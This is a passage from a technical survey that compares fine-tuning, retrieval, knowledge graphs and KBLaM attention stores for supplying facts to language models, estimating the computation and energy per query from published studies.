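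Izacard and colleagues ran a cleaner test using questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020, such as which club a footballer plays for. They trained Atlas on 248 of these questions with the 2017 answers and a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, and it answered 57.7% of the test questions correctly for 2017. When they swapped in a 2020 copy without further training, Atlas gave the correct 2020 answer to 53.1%. T5, which had no copy of Wikipedia to search, got 12.1% right for 2017 and 2.9% for 2020.

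Training on the 2020 answers as well would have brought the 2020 score to 60.5%, so the swap recovered most of the accuracy that retraining could. The 248 examples had mainly taught the model how to answer this type of question, and that carried over to the new facts. Encoding a new copy of Wikipedia takes about 1.5 GPU-hours at the speed used above, if a passage averages 100 tokens.

### Fine-tuning and retrieval on the same facts

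Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, compared the two methods using the same Wikipedia text and three 7-billion-parameter models: Mistral, Llama 2 and Orca 2. For fine-tuning, they continued the models' pre-training on the text for up to five passes, using four A100s. For retrieval, they added up to five passages of the text to the prompt. Unlike T5, these models could use the passages without special training, so they did not need the retrieval training stage that Atlas did.

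The first test used five MMLU subjects, such as anatomy and astronomy, which the models had already met in pre-training. Averaged over all models and subjects, with and without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were:

- 54.0% for the original models
- 55.4% after fine-tuning
- 60.1% with retrieval
- 59.3% with both

Retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of the 30 comparisons, but the published retrieval scores somewhat overstate its benefit. Ovadia and colleagues tested retrieval with one to five passages and found no reliable pattern in which number worked best. For anatomy, astronomy, biology and chemistry, their main comparison reports the best of the five scores. Averaging the five instead reduces the gain from retrieval on these subjects from 6.8 points to 4.1, which is still more than the 1.7 points from fine-tuning.

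The second test covered events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia passages about these events, and the researchers kept 910 of them. Random guessing would score 25%. The researchers fine-tuned the models in two ways, once on the original passages and once with ten paraphrases of each passage, also written by GPT-4.

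| | Mistral (%) | Llama 2 (%) | Orca 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the passages | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| Fine-tuned with paraphrases | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| Retrieval | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| Retrieval and fine-tuning with paraphrases | 83.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 |

The test favours retrieval because each question comes from a single passage that is also in the index. A hospital or a law firm would have many questions that need several documents or that no document answers directly. But the fine-tuned models had trained on the same passages, and even the best of them got about four in ten questions wrong.

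Fine-tuning also made the models worse at using retrieved passages. With retrieval, Llama 2's score fell from 58.5% to 32.6% after fine-tuning on the original passages. Ovadia and colleagues suggest that training on new text can damage abilities the model already had, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

### Why one copy is enough for an index

Accuracy rose with every increase in the number of paraphrases, for all three models. This is partly because a training step makes particular words more likely after the words that came before them. If a passage reads "The storm reached Florida on 30 August", the model learns to complete that sentence, but the question may be which storm arrived on that date. Models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Each new wording links the fact to more starting points, so a question is more likely to match one of them.

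An index needs only one copy of the passage containing a fact. The retriever finds the passage by its overall similarity to the question, and the model reads the fact in the prompt. The general reading skill it learned in pre-training works even for facts that were not in its training data.

The difference in computation is large. Suppose a passage has 256 tokens and the model 7 billion parameters, as in the experiment. GPT-4's size isn't public, so assume that a 70-billion-parameter model writes the ten paraphrases. For one passage, the operations are roughly:

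| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Encoding the passage once for an index, with a 335-million-parameter retriever | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Five training passes over the original | 5.4 × 10¹³ |
| Five training passes over ten paraphrases | 5.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Writing the ten paraphrases | 7.2 × 10¹⁴ |

Writing the paraphrases and training on them takes more than 7,000 times as many operations as encoding the passage. But retrieval adds computation to every query, because the model has to read the retrieved passage. Reading one such passage takes the 7-billion-parameter model 3.6 × 10¹² operations, so the two methods would have used the same amount of computation after about 350 queries for each passage in the corpus. At two questions per passage, the 910 questions came from about 455 passages, for a total of about 160,000 queries. A corpus ten times larger would need ten times as many queries, even if people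 asked about only a small part of it. The estimate also assumes equal accuracy, and fine-tuning was much less accurate than retrieval in this experiment.

### The reply from synthetic data

Defenders of fine-tuning can argue that continued training on plain text is a weak method and that the results with paraphrases suggest a better one. Developers now often use a language model to turn documents into synthetic training data, such as questions and answers, summaries or rewordings. This data presents each fact in many forms, including the form in which users will ask about it.

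Question-and-answer pairs also have limits. *FineTuneBench* (2024) tested how well commercial fine-tuning services teach models new knowledge. It found that the tuned models had trouble generalising beyond their training examples, according to *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026). *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. This removes the need for a larger model to write the data, but the model still has to generate those outputs before training can start.

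*HPC-LLM* (Shahin and Alsmadi, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate how much computation it takes to generate training data. The paper describes an assistant for supercomputer users, built by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with QLoRA on 9,000 to 24,000 question-answer pairs. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote most of the pairs, three for each 350-word piece of documentation. If a pair averages 150 tokens, writing 21,000 pairs takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, and three training passes over them take about 3 × 10¹⁷. Generating the pairs therefore adds about 60% to the training computation, and probably a larger percentage to the energy.

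In the tests, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model performed nearly as well as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, which had generated most of the smaller model's training data. This shows that fine-tuning can help a small model catch up with a larger one. But every model in the comparison also had retrieved documentation in its prompt, so the result doesn't show that training could replace the documents.

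The gap between training and indexing is easier to see with a large corpus. *Towards EnergyGPT* used about 576 GPU-hours for full fine-tuning on a corpus of about 2.2 billion tokens. Encoding that corpus once with a 335-million-parameter retriever would take about 3 GPU-hours at the Commission's speed, or about 0.5% of the fine-tuning time. However, a retrieval system might not have improved the model's answers as much.

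### Style, format and skill

The case for fine-tuning is stronger when the task isn't mainly about facts. An organisation may want every answer in two sentences, in the tone of its own documents, or in a format that another program can read. An index of product manuals contains nothing about this. The developer can describe these requirements in the prompt or add examples, but the model then has to process those tokens on every query. Skills such as programming are even harder to supply in a prompt, because a passage about a skill doesn't make the model much better at it.

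The medical models of Sudhi and colleagues fit this pattern, since most of Qwen3-8B's improvement came on the tests that marked a correct answer wrong if its wording differed. *T-RAG* (2024) also combines the two methods, in a question-answering system for an organisation's documents. According to the paper, fine-tuning adapts a model's tone and writing style, and retrieval makes updates easy.

The gains from fine-tuning and retrieval should add up if the two methods supply different things, and in one case they did. In *RAG vs Fine-tuning*, Balaguer, Benara and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on questions and answers generated from the text of agricultural documents. They worked with Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than 6 percentage points, and retrieval added another 5.

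Ovadia and colleagues found no such addition, probably because they trained on plain text, whereas Balaguer and colleagues trained on questions and answers like those in the test. Training on plain text taught the models nothing about how to answer questions and may have disrupted what they already knew about answering them.

Fine-tuning may also help a model combine facts from more documents than a few retrieved passages can cover. In one experiment by Balaguer and colleagues, the fine-tuned model used information from different regions to answer questions about a specific place, and the similarity of its answers to the reference answers rose from 47% to 72%.

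### Four systems on the same car manuals

None of the studies discussed here took one task and measured the full energy use of the original model, a fine-tuned model, a retrieval system and a system combining fine-tuning with retrieval. Sudhi and colleagues measured the energy use of models before and after fine-tuning, while *RAGMark* (2026) and *On the Effectiveness of Proposed Techniques to Reduce Energy Consumption* (2026) measured retrieval systems without comparing them with fine-tuned models. Sturm and colleagues tested all four at the carmaker BMW but calculated costs in dollars.

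The researchers used GPT-4o to write question-answer pairs from 2,168 sections of car manuals and 3,456 vehicle fault reports. They trained models on about 14,000 pairs from the manuals and 11,000 from the fault reports, and kept another 1,417 and 2,294, respectively, for testing. They tried GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on both sets, and Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters on the manuals. GPT-4o also judged whether the models' answers were correct.

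Retrieval was consistently more accurate than fine-tuning. For GPT-4o, fine-tuning made no detectable difference on the manuals. Adding fine-tuning to retrieval made no detectable difference for either Llama model. The comparison slightly favors retrieval, because the index contains every section, while the training questions may miss a fact needed to answer a test question. A company that fine-tunes a model would have the same problem, though, since it can't know in advance what its users will ask.

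Fine-tuning did shorten the answers, from an average of 233 tokens for the original 70-billion-parameter Llama to 19 for the tuned one.

Sturm and colleagues derived a price per token for the Llama models from the rent of a server, about $2.96 per GPU-hour, and how many tokens it could process. Dividing their published price for an average question by the rent gives an estimate of the GPU-hours it uses. The figures below are for a fully used server answering questions about the manuals, with five retrieved sections per question.

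| System | Answer length, 3-billion model (tokens) | GPU-hours per million questions | Answer length, 70-billion model (tokens) | GPU-hours per million questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 207 | 28 | 233 | 125 |
| Fine-tuned | 20 | 12 | 19 | 48 |
| Retrieval | 51 | 35 | 88 | 148 |
| Both | 22 | 32 | 22 | 124 |

Retrieval increased GPU time by less than a third over the original model, although it nearly tripled the length of the prompt. Its answers were much shorter, probably because the model could take the fact from the passage instead of writing at length without stating it. With both methods, the 70-billion-parameter model used about the same GPU time as the original.

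Fine-tuning alone used by far the least energy, but its answers were less accurate than those of the retrieval system. The combined system is a fairer comparison because it was about as accurate as retrieval alone. Sturm and colleagues assumed that fine-tuning took at most one hour, on one GPU for the small model and four for the large one. If so, the energy saved by the combined system's shorter answers would offset the training after about 430,000 questions for the small model and 170,000 for the large one. They also assumed that the system would be updated after seven days. Offsetting the training in that time would take about 61,000 questions a day for the small model and 24,000 for the large one. Including the energy GPT-4o used to write the training pairs would raise these numbers.

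The study's own measure of cost leads to a different ranking. It starts from the expected cost of a correct answer, G ÷ S, where G is the cost of one attempt and S the share of attempts that succeed. Sturm and colleagues then add the cost of a person checking each answer, V, and of finding the answer by hand, H, if the user gives up:

cost = (G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) ÷ (1 − R(1 − S))

R is the probability that the user tries again after a wrong answer. V is set at $0.10 and H at $1. An attempt by the small Llama model with retrieval costs about $0.0001, so human work accounts for nearly all of the total, and the most accurate system has the lowest total cost almost regardless of its computing cost. On the fault reports, one unadapted model was wrong so often that each solved question cost $1.43, more than doing the work by hand.

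The same formula could use energy instead of dollars, with G as the energy per attempt. It would have to stop treating each attempt as an independent chance of success, because a model that doesn't have a fact will usually fail again however often the user repeats the question. For such questions, a low-energy attempt by a fine-tuned model saves no energy, because someone still has to look up the answer.

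Other recent comparisons are harder to interpret. *Agri-MRAG* (2026) describes a retrieval system that answers questions about photographs of crops. The system scored well above AgriChat, a model fine-tuned on agricultural images, on two measures of word overlap with reference answers. The two systems differ in more than retrieval, so the gap can't be attributed to retrieval alone. Word overlap is also a poor measure of correctness, and a system can score higher by matching the style of the references.

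## The energy used by working retrieval systems

Sturm and colleagues calculated the cost of retrieval from server rental prices, assuming the server was fully used. A few recent studies have measured or estimated the energy used by whole retrieval systems, including the search and any extra calls to the language model. The energy per question varies widely with the design, and the designs that use the most energy don't always give the best answers.

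### One question, step by step

A typical system handles a question in five steps:

1. A small network turns the question into a vector (embedding).
2. A database finds the stored chunks of text with the most similar vectors.
3. A second program scores those chunks again and keeps the best ones (reranking). Many systems skip this step.
4. The language model reads its instructions, the chunks and the question.
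5. The language model writes the answer, one token at a time.

The table gives rough estimates for an 8-billion-parameter model and a store of 500,000 chunks of 320 tokens each. As in earlier examples, the GPU performs 10¹⁴ operations per second at 300 W. The processor that searches the vectors reads 50 GB of memory per second at 100 W.

| Step | Work | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | A 335-million-parameter network reads 20 tokens | 0.04 |
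| Search | Comparison with every stored vector of 1,024 numbers | 4 |
| Reranking | A network of the same size reads 50 chunks | 34 |
| Reading | The language model reads 10 chunks | 154 |
| Writing | The language model writes 200 tokens | 58 |

The total is about 250 joules, or 0.07 Wh, and reading takes about 60% of it. The figure for writing relies on *Context Is Not Free* (2026), which models an output token as using six times the energy of an input token. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on eight A100s, reading a token takes 0.305 joules and writing one takes 1.83. A token whose keys and values are already cached takes only 0.015 joules.

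The factor of six applies to a server that writes roughly 5 to 17 answers at once. A GPU that writes one answer at a time uses far more energy per token. At 55 tokens per second and 300 W, a 200-token answer would take about 1,100 joules, over four times the total in the table. The largest use of energy therefore shifts from reading to writing when a server is quiet rather than busy.

Published energy estimates for chat systems are also higher when the input is long. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of energy estimates, gives reference values of 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer and 2.9 Wh for a chat over a long document. It gives only 0.0034 Wh for extractive question answering, the SQuAD task from the BERT measurements, in which a small model marks the answer in a passage instead of writing one. If users only need a name or a date from a known passage, a small fine-tuned reader could find it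 using about a hundredth of the energy of a short chat answer.

### Ten versions of a company's system

Guo, Gao and Bogner (2026) measured a close copy of ChatRAG in *On the Effectiveness of Proposed Techniques to Reduce Energy Consumption*. ChatRAG is a chatbot that the Dutch consultancy Software Improvement Group built to answer questions from internal documents. For the copy, they replaced those documents with the ones from CRAG, a public set of varied factual questions, and cut the text into 501,916 chunks of about 320 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers on a gaming GPU with 24 GB of memory. The embedding network, the database and everything else ran on the computer's main processor.

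The study compared the original system with nine variants. Each of the ten answered the same 2,606 questions in ten trials, after 100 warm-up questions. A program called Kepler measured the power used by the processor, memory and GPU and divided the energy among the system's components. Another language model, DeepSeek-V2, judged the answers.

The original system got 619 questions right on average, or 23.75%. That is low, but it matches the published CRAG result for the same language model. The table shows changes relative to the original system, so a 10% fall in correct answers means a fall from 23.75% to about 21.4%. The last column shows each system's energy per correct answer, with the original system set to 100.

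| Change to the system | Energy | Correct answers | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold 0.68 instead of 0.58 | no clear change | no clear change | about 100 |
| Similarity threshold 0.78 | −20.7% | +1.7% | 78 |
| Similarity threshold 0.88 | −51.0% | −71.3% | 171 |
| BM25S reranker | −32.6% | −11.0% | 76 |
| Vectors of 768 numbers instead of 1,024 | −20.0% | no clear change | 80 |
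| Vectors of 384 numbers | −38.1% | +1.7% | 61 |
| HNSW index | −58.6% | −22.0% | 53 |
| IVFFlat index | −59.8% | −32.0% | 59 |
| Prefix caching | no clear change | no clear change | about 100 |
| Threshold 0.78 and vectors of 384 numbers | −46.7% | no clear change | 53 |

The similarity threshold is the lowest score at which a chunk is sent to the language model. In a sample of 100 questions, the average score was 0.78. Raising the threshold to 0.78 removed chunks that evidently contributed little. Raising it to 0.88 also removed most of the useful ones, and accuracy fell to 6.8%. That version used half the energy per question but 71% more per correct answer. A developer can't copy the value 0.78 to another system, because different embedding networks produce different ranges of scores.

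BM25S scores chunks by the words they share with the question, which doesn't require a GPU. Guo and colleagues used it to pass fewer chunks to the language model. This saved more energy than the 0.78 threshold did, but it also removed some chunks that the model needed.

The two improvements of 1.7% are too small to matter, since each amounts to about 11 more correct answers out of 2,606. They are statistically significant across the ten trials, but every trial used the same questions, so the test mainly shows that random variation in the model's wording didn't cause the difference. Another set of questions could easily reverse it. The energy savings are much larger and more likely to recur with other questions.

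Combining the 0.78 threshold with the smallest vectors saved 46.7%, slightly less than the 51% expected if the two savings were independent. Shorter vectors also change the distribution of similarity scores, so a developer who changes the embedding network should choose the threshold again.

The HNSW index used as much energy per correct answer as this combination, but it answered only 18.5% of the questions correctly, while the combination stayed close to 24%. As Sturm's cost formula showed, the energy used by a failed attempt can matter less than the work someone must then do to find the answer.

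### Why the missing index enlarged the savings

The original system had no vector index, so the database compared each question with all 501,916 stored vectors. At four bytes per number, this is about 2.1 GB of data per question. Vectors of 384 numbers cut this to 0.8 GB.

An index avoids comparing the question with most of the stored vectors. HNSW links each vector to similar ones in a layered graph, and the search follows these links towards the question. IVFFlat sorts the vectors into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest the question. Both cut the response time by more than three quarters.

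A system that already has an index can't make this saving again. It would also gain less from shorter vectors, because each search reads only a small part of the store. Some of the 38.1% would remain, because the smaller embedding networks that produced the shorter vectors take less computation to run on each question.

The search affected the whole machine's energy use, even though the database itself used only a small part of the energy. The database's share was above 4% in every version without an index and noticeably lower with one. While a slow search runs, the GPU waits and the rest of the computer keeps drawing power. The GPU's share of the total was lowest, at 28.3%, in the version with the 0.88 threshold and the version with the reranker.

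Indexing saved energy partly by shortening the search and partly because both indexes passed fewer chunks to the language model. The model had less to read but missed useful passages. The default settings probably caused this. ChatRAG requested up to 150 chunks, but an HNSW search in pgvector, the database extension it used, returns at most 40 by default, and an IVFFlat search covers only one cluster. Guo and colleagues kept these defaults and suggest that searching more clusters would recover some of the accuracy. That would also use more energy, so an index tuned to keep the original accuracy would save less than 60%.

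The original system was also easy to improve because its limit of 150 chunks, at 320 tokens each, allowed up to 48,000 tokens of text. Sturm and colleagues used five retrieved sections per question, so a system like theirs has much less surplus text to remove.

### Why caching failed

Prefix caching saves energy only when prompts begin with the same text. In ChatRAG, only 1.09% of lookups in the GPU's cache found anything to reuse, and energy use didn't fall.

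The prompt contained a different set of chunks for each question. The questions also shared little wording, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Guo and colleagues also attribute the result to short prompts, but that is hard to reconcile with a system that fetches up to 150 chunks. The lack of overlap is enough to explain the result.

This test was close to the worst case for caching, because each question appeared only once per trial. Employees of one company are more likely to repeat questions and to need the same few documents. The experiment also used the standard prefix cache of vLLM, the program that served the model, although the idea came from RAGCache, which organises stored keys and values in a tree so that prompts beginning with the same documents can share them. A help desk with a few popular manuals might save energy through caching, but ChatRAG's result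 can't show how much.

### Checking the answer in two climate chatbots

ChatRAG calls the language model once per question. Many newer systems are "agentic", meaning the model also plans searches, evaluates the results or checks the draft answer. Each of these steps needs another call, and the model may process the same passages again.

In *The Energy Footprint of LLM-Based Environmental Analysis*, Bao, He and colleagues (2026) estimated the energy used by two working retrieval systems, ChatNetZero and ChatNDC, which are chatbots that answer questions about climate policy. They compared both with OpenAI's general model GPT-4o-mini on real users' questions. They divided each chatbot's work into retrieval, generation and checks for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They repeated the test at different times of day and from different locations.

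The more agentic workflows used substantially more energy, especially where extra calls verified the answer, and the quality of the answers didn't necessarily improve in proportion. A comparison with a general model therefore has to cover more than retrieval, because a system that finds a few short passages efficiently can use up the energy it saved by checking its answer several times.

Verifying an answer can take almost as much energy as generating it. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model in *Context Is Not Free* reads 3,000 tokens of passages and writes a 200-token answer. At the modelled rates, this takes about 1,280 joules. A checker using the same model then reads the passages and the answer and writes a 100-token verdict, which takes another 1,160 joules and adds about 90%. If the server can reuse the keys and values for the passages, the check takes only about 290 joules and adds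 23%.

Caching works better here than it did in ChatRAG, because the same passages appear in both prompts for a question. The developer has to put them at the start of each prompt, before the instructions that differ. A smaller checking model would also use less energy, though it couldn't reuse the larger model's keys and values.

The estimates for GPT-4o-mini are uncertain because only OpenAI can meter its servers. Outsiders have to infer the energy from response times, likely hardware and other clues. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025), which estimates the energy use of many commercial models, gives 0.42 ± 0.13 Wh for a short query to the larger GPT-4o. That margin is about 30%, so small differences between systems mean little.

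It is also hard to say how much the checks improved the answers. *Evaluating ChatNetZero, an LLM-Chatbot to Demystify Climate Pledges* (Hsu, Laney and colleagues, 2024) compared an earlier version of ChatNetZero with GPT-4, Gemini and two other chatbots. ChatNetZero, which had a module to prevent hallucinations, gave more accurate answers when judged against the original documents, but the experts surveyed still preferred longer answers with more context. A verification step can therefore remove errors without raising readers' ratings, and a study that relies on those ratings could undervalue it.

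Hsu, one of the researchers behind the energy study, also helped develop ChatNetZero, so the study's unfavourable finding about agentic workflows did not come from a competitor. The chatbot's developers have since changed its design. According to Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity*, it now retrieves only relevant material instead of processing whole documents, and shows users an estimate of the energy for each query. It can also answer questions such as how many German companies have set net-zero targets. An ordinary database can count those records with very little computation and no risk of a hallucinated total.

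### A smaller model to read the passages

A developer can also save energy by using a smaller language model. *Evaluating Cost-Efficiency of LLMs in a RAG Setup on Polish Wikipedia* (Smits and Walkowiak, 2026) tested models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 1,000 Polish questions, using an Nvidia H100. PLLuM-12, a Polish model with 12 billion parameters, matched the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model and used 83% less energy. Models with more than 12 billion parameters performed only slightly better.

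The energy saving is almost exactly what the 2ND rule predicts, although operation counts can be a poor guide to energy. If both models process the same number of tokens, the smaller one needs 12/70 of the operations, or 83% fewer.

GPT-4o judged the quality by comparing pairs of answers. Smits and Walkowiak converted its choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength *s* such that

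probability that A beats B = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B)

Two models with equal strengths each win half the time. The strengths reflect which answers the judge prefers, so, like the experts' ratings of ChatNetZero, they can be equal even when one model's answers are more often correct.

Retrieval probably helped the smaller model keep up, as it did for the smallest Pythia model on trivia. PLLuM's training on Polish text may have helped too, in which case part of the saving per query depends on energy its developers had already used for that training.

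The 83% saving applies only to the language model's energy, so the saving for the whole system depends on the model's share of the total. If the model accounts for 80% of a system's energy, replacing it in this way cuts the total by about 66%. If it accounts for only 28%, the GPU's share in two versions of ChatRAG, the total falls by about 23%. A developer with a slow, unindexed search should also fix the search.

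### Training a model to search less

Fine-tuning can also make retrieval itself more efficient, by teaching the model how to look for facts and when to stop.

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC-RAG*, tried this on questions that need several facts, such as which city the author of a certain book was born in. Their system works in rounds:

1. The language model rewrites the question as several different search queries.
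2. For each query, a search program retrieves passages, and the model condenses them into a short set of notes.
3. The model writes an answer from each set of notes and judges whether it is good enough.
4. The model picks the best answer and merges the notes.
5. If the chosen answer passed the check, the system stops. Otherwise it starts another round.

A round with two search queries takes about nine calls to the language model: three for each query, one to write the queries, one to choose an answer and one to merge the notes. Six rounds take about 54 calls. An untrained model often misjudges whether its answer is good enough, so it wastes rounds or stops too early.

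Yang and colleagues used LoRA to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of better and worse decisions. The better search query was the one that found more of the needed passages. The better stopping decision was to stop if the answer was correct and to continue if it was not. They gave extra weight to cases where the model should have continued but stopped, because the system can't correct a wrong answer after it has stopped.

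The tuned model scored at least as well as the best untuned configuration and used substantially fewer tokens per question. Across five sets of questions, the whole system beat earlier retrieval systems by an average of 6.2 F1 points and used fewer resources for inference.

They measured tokens and response time but not energy, so the energy saved has to be estimated, and it depends on whether training removed input or output tokens. Suppose an untuned system uses 20,000 tokens per question and training halves that. A LoRA run of 2 kWh, similar to the medical run for Qwen3-8B, would save as much energy as it used after about 15,000 questions if all the saved tokens were input, at the 0.048 joules per token assumed in the table above. If they were all output, at the 0.68 joules per token estimated earlier for a 7-billion-parameter model, it would take about 1,100 questions. Collecting the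 training pairs uses additional energy upfront, because the system has to run many times to show which decisions work.

This kind of training should also outlast changes to the documents, as Atlas's training did when its developers replaced its copy of Wikipedia.

### What knowledge graphs add before the first answer

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples and links them into a network, so a program can go from a book to its author and then to the author's birthplace. *DAGR* (Six, Dufraisse and de Chalendar, 2025) used such a graph to answer complex questions and reported the energy used to prepare the questions separately from the energy used to answer them.

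A 32-billion-parameter model first splits each question into simpler ones. For each simpler question, the system retrieves a small piece of the graph, and a Llama 2 model answers from it. The system uses that answer to help find the next piece. It then merges the pieces, and a Llama 2 model uses them to answer the original question.

Splitting all the questions in two datasets, about 39,000 in total, took 3.87 kWh. Answering the roughly 5,200 questions in the test sets took between 4.62 and 5.94 kWh, depending on the model. If each total covers one pass, splitting took about 0.1 Wh per question, and answering with the 7-billion-parameter model took about 0.9 Wh.

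In a working system, the 0.1 Wh counts toward the energy per query, because the system can't split a question until a user asks it. The figure would probably also be higher, since a live system can't process thousands of questions in large batches.

A smaller model can't easily take over this step. When a 7-billion-parameter model split the questions, accuracy on the harder dataset fell from 54.9% to 49.2%, below the 52.1% from an earlier method that doesn't split questions.

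Saving energy on the answers was easier. Six and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama for the partial questions and the 13-billion-parameter version only for the final answer. This took 4.95 kWh, 17% less than using the larger model throughout, with almost the same accuracy.

The method makes 4.8 language model calls per question on the harder dataset, compared with 13.3 and 22.6 for two systems that explore the graph step by step. But it makes more calls than the earlier method without splitting, which retrieves one piece of the graph and answers directly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the extra calls added 2.8 points of accuracy on the harder dataset and 1.4 on the easier one.

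RoG, which fine-tunes the same 7-billion-parameter Llama to plan paths through the graph, was considerably more accurate than DAGR, scoring 62.6% and 85.7% on the two datasets compared with 54.9% and 71.9%. This suggests how much accuracy training can add to retrieval, but there is no matching figure for the energy used to train RoG.

DAGR also needs some training. It leaves the language models frozen but trains a small network to turn pieces of the graph into vectors that the models can use. This training takes far more computation than the small network's size suggests, because the correction signal has to pass back through the frozen model. Ten passes through the harder dataset with the 7-billion-parameter Llama would take about 3.5 kWh at the speed and power used above, or less if training stopped early. The published energy figures don't include this training, encoding the graph for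 search or building the graph.

Building the graph can take the most energy if an organisation has only ordinary documents. In a rough comparison, encoding ChatRAG's 501,916 chunks once with a 335-million-parameter network would take about 0.09 kWh, while using an 8-billion-parameter model to process every chunk and generate 100 tokens of triples for each would take about 6.2 kWh, nearly 70 times as much.

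To compare such systems fairly, a developer can spread this energy over the queries that benefit from it:

energy per query = energy to answer + (preparation energy ÷ queries until the next rebuild)

With 1,000 queries a day and a full rebuild every week, the vector index would add about 0.01 Wh to each query. The graph would add 0.9 Wh, as much as DAGR's smaller model used per question. If the organisation processed only new and changed documents, and these made up 1% of the collection each week, the graph would add about 0.01 Wh per query after the first build.

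## Storing facts as attention vectors: KBLaM

DAGR has to search its graph and put the results into a prompt before its language model can answer. In KBLaM, a design from Microsoft Research, the model instead attends to every fact in the store while it reads the question, so it needs no separate search. Each fact takes up only as much room as one token. In *KBLaM*, Wang, Isazawa and colleagues (2024) added such a store to an already trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model without changing its original weights.

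### One fact, one key and one value

KBLaM works as follows:

1. A program turns documents into triples of a name, a property and a value, such as "Aurora Pump, purpose, to drain flooded cellars".
2. A ready-made sentence encoder turns "the purpose of Aurora Pump" into one vector and "to drain flooded cellars" into another.
3. For each layer of the language model, two trained matrices, called linear adapters, convert the first vector into a key and the second into a value. Both have the same size as those of an ordinary token.
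4. Each token of the prompt attends to all the facts and to the tokens before it. The facts don't attend to each other or to the prompt.

With M facts, the attention output for token n is

yₙ = (Σₘ exp(sₙₘ) × vₘ + Σᵢ exp(wₙᵢ) × vᵢ) ÷ (Σₘ exp(sₙₘ) + Σᵢ exp(wₙᵢ))

The sums over m cover the facts, and the sums over i cover the prompt up to token n. Each v is a value vector. The score sₙₘ measures how well token n matches fact m, and wₙᵢ measures how well it matches token i. Each score is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, divided by √D, where D is the number of entries in each vector. The queries for the facts come from a separate trained matrix in each layer. Without any facts, the formula reduces to ordinary attention.

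For M facts and a prompt of N tokens, the table of attention scores has N rows and M + N columns, so Wang and colleagues call this rectangular attention. Its computation grows as O((M + N)ND). Doubling the number of facts roughly doubles the computation, whereas doubling the length of an ordinary text quadruples the computation for attention.

Because the facts are independent, their order doesn't matter, and a developer can change one by recalculating only its key and value. In a cached text, by contrast, changing one word invalidates the stored vectors for everything after it.

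### Ten thousand facts and a 50-token question

Suppose a store holds 10,000 triples, each 20 tokens long as text, and a user asks a 50-token question. KBLaM calculates about 50 × 10,050, or 0.5 million, attention scores per head and layer. A model that read all the triples as text would compare 200,050 tokens with each other and calculate 40 billion scores, or half that if the software skips comparisons with later tokens.

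Caching removes most of this difference. If the server already holds the keys and values for the text, only the question's 50 tokens are new, and they need 10 million scores. That is 20 times as many as in KBLaM, because each triple is 20 tokens long.

The papers on KBLaM and the related systems below report memory, running time or throughput, so energy estimates have to start from GPU time or operation counts. The table uses 10¹⁴ operations per second and 300 W, as in earlier examples. It includes the rest of the model's computation and adds a system that retrieves five triples and puts them in the prompt.

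| How the model gets the facts | Scores per head and layer | Operations to read the prompt | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBLaM | 0.5 million | 1.1 × 10¹² | 3 |
| Five retrieved triples, as text | 0.02 million | 2.4 × 10¹² | 7 |
| All the text, already cached | 10 million | 6.0 × 10¹² | 18 |
| All the text, read afresh | 40 billion | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 41,000 |

The last row is the least realistic because the Llama model in the experiments accepts only about 8,000 tokens. Retrieval is the strongest alternative, and KBLaM uses only about 4 joules less. That saving disappears during a long answer because each new token also attends to all 10,000 facts, which adds about 40% to the computation for that token. After about 200 tokens of output, KBLaM has used as many operations as retrieval.

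Wang and colleagues found KBLaM faster than a system with five retrieved triples at every store size they tested, not counting search time. The two systems used the same amount of memory when the store held 512 triples.

Caching text saves computation, but the caches are large and can be slow to load. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) found that reusing a cache already in memory took 9 to 50 times less computation than rereading the text with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, so caching reduced total computation by the second reading. *SIFT* (2026) estimates that caches for the most popular fifth of a retrieval collection would take about 268 TB of storage, and loading a cache from disk can take longer than calculating it again.

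A server could also cache each passage separately and combine the caches as needed. According to *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (2026), this makes answers worse because the passages haven't attended to each other. KBLaM's facts don't attend to each other either, but a triple usually makes sense without its neighbours.

### Training on invented facts

The adapters need training before the model can use the store. Wang and colleagues had GPT invent about 45,000 names, each with a description, a purpose and a set of objectives, for a total of about 135,000 triples. They told GPT to make the descriptions, purposes and objectives unrelated to the names, so that the language model couldn't guess the answers. Training took 20,000 steps with 400 question-answer pairs each, and every question came with a store of 10 to 100 facts.

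Training the adapters took 24 to 48 hours on one 80 GB GPU. At 400 W, that is 10–19 kWh, roughly four to seven times as much as the largest medical LoRA run. A developer has to train them only once for each language model, because they learn to translate the encoder's vectors into ones the model can use, and this translation also works for new facts.

KBLaM's answers about invented facts held back from training were roughly as good as those of the same model with the triples in its prompt. KBLaM could fit more than 10,000 triples on one A100, while the model with triples in its prompt ran out of memory above 200.

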